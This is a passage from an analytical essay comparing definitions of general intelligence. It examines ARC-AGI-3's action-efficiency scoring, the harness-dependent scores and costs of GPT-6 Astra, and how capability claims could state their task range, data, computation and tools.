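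Goldfeder and colleagues call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no finite system could do well in every computable environment. But Legg and Hutter defined a scale, on which even a poor agent has a score. A score near the maximum doesn't require doing well in every environment either, because the environments' weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of them account for all but a tiny part of the score. A finite table that copied AIXI's actions for long enough could come within 1% of the maximum. Such a table would probably be astronomically large, and nobody knows how to compute it. Goldfeder and colleagues are almost certainly right that nobody will build one, but the reason is the resources it would require, which their argument doesn't estimate.

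They are right that Legg and Hutter's scale isn't yet a usable test, as Legg and Hutter said themselves. But Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has the same problem, because its definition sets no deadline for adapting. A system could meet it by learning each task "given enough time", as Hassabis put it. The speed measure is meant to prevent this, but it needs a unit. Suppose a thousand robots practise together and learn to stack shelves in an hour, while a single robot of another design takes ten hours. The group is ten times faster by the clock, but it used a hundred times as much practice.

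Goldfeder and colleagues also admit that they haven't defined "utility", their criterion for which tasks outside the human range count. They consider the exact definition largely irrelevant to their argument. It matters for measurement, though, even if it may not matter for their case for specialisation. If one system learns laboratory tasks in an hour and household tasks in a week, and another does the reverse, we can't rank them without deciding how much weight to give each kind of task. Chollet doesn't set these weights either, but anyone who uses his formula has to state them.

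| Definition | Tasks | What lowers the score | What is free |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legg and Hutter | all computable environments, mostly simple ones | reward lost while learning | computation, built-in knowledge |
| Chollet | any stated range, weighted by value | prior knowledge and experience | computation, time, energy |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | ten human abilities | weak abilities, including slowness | training data, money |
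| Chen and colleagues | almost all human cognitive tasks | tasks the system can't do | the cost of learning |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | human tasks and other useful ones | slow adaptation | unclear until someone chooses a unit |

### Counting moves in unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from Chollet's ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test in which efficiency is part of the score. The test has 135 small video games, 55 of which the foundation uses to test companies' models. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player is not told the controls, the rules or the goal, and the game waits for each move.

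If a good human player completes a level in h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, with a small bonus for beating the human. A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. The foundation stops a model after about five times as many actions as the human needed, so a completed level is worth at least about 4%.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that plays the first four levels as well as the human but never finishes the fifth gets 67%. One that finishes all five but takes twice as many actions as the human gets only 25%, so the scoring rewards efficient play much more than finishing every level.

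The foundation chose the number of actions as a single proxy for data, time, computation and risk. Fewer actions mean less data and fewer chances to make a serious mistake. But the count is a poor measure of computation. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that reasoning between moves isn't counted, so a model could simulate a million moves before making one. ARC Prize reports the cost in dollars separately.

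The foundation says humans can solve all the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. It doesn't follow that any one person could finish them all.

Models improved very quickly. When the foundation revised its paper in April, the best score was 0.5%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's newest model at the time.

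### One model with two scores

The two scores came from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's Standard harness kept only the notes Astra wrote from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter also kept the model's reasoning and condensed the history when it became too long.

Cui, Wei and He objected, in a discussion of Turing completeness, that what a fixed model can compute depends on the software that selects which text to show it. Here the same dependence made a difference of 37 percentage points.

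The better memory also saved money. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the 99.9% run cost $18,817, while the 62.7% run cost about $26,000. In cases Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.66 times faster. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter.

ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust special software. In early tests, a harness built by researchers at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The researchers had built their knowledge of some games into the harness, and it didn't help elsewhere.

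The Provider Adapter is different because it contains no strategies for the games. In July, after OpenAI complained about GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, Chollet said that general settings available to every customer were fair, "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*). By that rule, both of Astra's scores are legitimate. But many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

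Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but it cost an estimated 34 times as much as a person. Its 55 games cost $18,817, or about $342 each. The designers intended people to be able to finish a game in about 20 minutes, which would cost $10 at $30 an hour. By contrast, Redwood Research estimated from METR's time horizons that leading models cost about 3% as much as people, so a model's cost advantage can depend heavily on the task.

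### Specialists and generalists

Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialists to beat generalists because resources are finite. On a given computer, the best possible program for folding proteins must be at least as good at it as the best program that can also fold laundry, because adding a requirement can only rule out programs. But nobody knows how to build either one, so in practice a generalist can beat a specialist if its developers have more money, or if it learns something from one task that helps with another.

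Chess engines and AlphaFold are strong examples in favor of specialization. Chess has fixed rules and fast search improves play, so an engine gains nothing from knowing about history or cooking. AlphaFold's designers chose its structure and training to suit one scientific problem.

Mathematics and programming are strong examples for the generalists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath and claims the best results in software engineering with the same model. OpenAI had already announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, which also finished a Pokémon game, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem. These are a developer's reports about its own models, and we don't know how well a specialist with the same budget would have done. They are still good evidence that a system can be broad without being mediocre at everything.

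Whether breadth helps probably depends on how much the tasks have in common. ARC Prize tests for this to make sure its games are different enough. It checks whether one program can solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Proofs and computer programs share a lot of structure, much more than proteins and laundry do, so a system that learns both proofs and programs may be able to use the same knowledge for both.

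A claim of generality should also state the budget. ARC Prize also holds a competition for purpose-built systems, which must work within strict limits on computation. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning system scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, while a later general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with the Provider Adapter. The competition uses a different set of games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company might choose the general model if it has plenty of money and the purpose-built system if it has only one computer.

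A general system can also build a specialist. Chollet's definition allows for this by separating the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces for a task. *Schema* (2026) describes such a system, which learns about unfamiliar environments by writing programs. Astra did something similar when it wrote down each game's rules as logical statements in a shorthand it had developed.

Building a specialist is worthwhile if the task comes up often enough. Suppose it costs $5 to have a general model do a task directly, or $10,000 to have it write and test a program that does the task for one cent. The program pays for itself after about 2,000 tasks. If the task comes up only ten times, using the general model directly is far cheaper, even though each task costs 500 times as much.

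Whether a generalist can play chess well depends partly on what we credit to it. If a general model writes a strong chess program without help, the program can fairly count as the model's achievement, provided that the stated resources include those used to write it. If the model downloads an existing engine, the claim should name the engine as a tool.

### Writing the claim down

Chollet suggested asking about any intelligent system's range of tasks, the highest skill it can reach, the knowledge it starts with, how efficiently it learns, and what training would suit it best. For a claim about a finished system, we also need to know the computation, time and tools it used. For GPT-6 Astra, the published figures allow a statement like this:

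| What to state | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Task range | 55 unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, each finished by at least two of ten people |
| Accuracy | 99.9%; fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels |
| Data | no practice on the test games; the amount of earlier training on similar games is unknown |
| Computation | about $342 per game, not counting training |
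| Time | no limit on thinking, because the games wait for each move |
| Tools | software that keeps the model's reasoning and condenses long histories |

The $342 also gives a rough idea of the amount of computation. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, lists OpenAI's price as $50 per million output tokens, so $342 would buy up to 6.8 million tokens, far more than a person writes while playing for 20 minutes.

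We can also infer that Astra finished every game. Not finishing the last level of a single five-level game would have lowered its score by about 0.6 percentage points, and it lost only 0.1. But 55 games are a small sample. If ARC Prize had picked them at random from a much larger collection in which Astra fails about one game in twenty, Astra would still have had a 5% chance of finishing all 55.

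A statement like this settles several arguments. Someone who says that Astra has mastered ARC-AGI-3 and someone who says that it scores 62.7% are both right, because they are allowing it different tools. Chen and colleagues can cite the accuracy line, and critics who care about learning from little data can cite the gap in the data line. Hassabis and LeCun could both accept the whole table, because it doesn't contradict Hassabis's claim about what an architecture could learn with unlimited resources, and it reports what a system does with the resources it has, which is how LeCun says systems should be judged.

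A claim about Carlsen's chess can take the same form. He plays better than any other person when the players have a few hours on the clock and no computer, and he loses to a program on an ordinary laptop. Once we have said that, it makes little difference whether we call him good at chess.

People can accept every line of such a statement and still disagree about which tasks are important, the question Goldfeder and colleagues left open. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who repeated Block's objection about lookup tables in the Daily Nous discussion, would also want to know how a system works, not only what it achieves and what resources it uses.

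The most important remaining question is how far a result extends beyond the tasks in the test. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though nobody has shown that it did. The Decoder reports that Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 much less there than on ARC-AGI-3. It worked out the rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Astra's results leave the same question open. Testing it on games whose designers had never seen ARC-AGI-3 would be a better check than another perfect score on the same 55 games.
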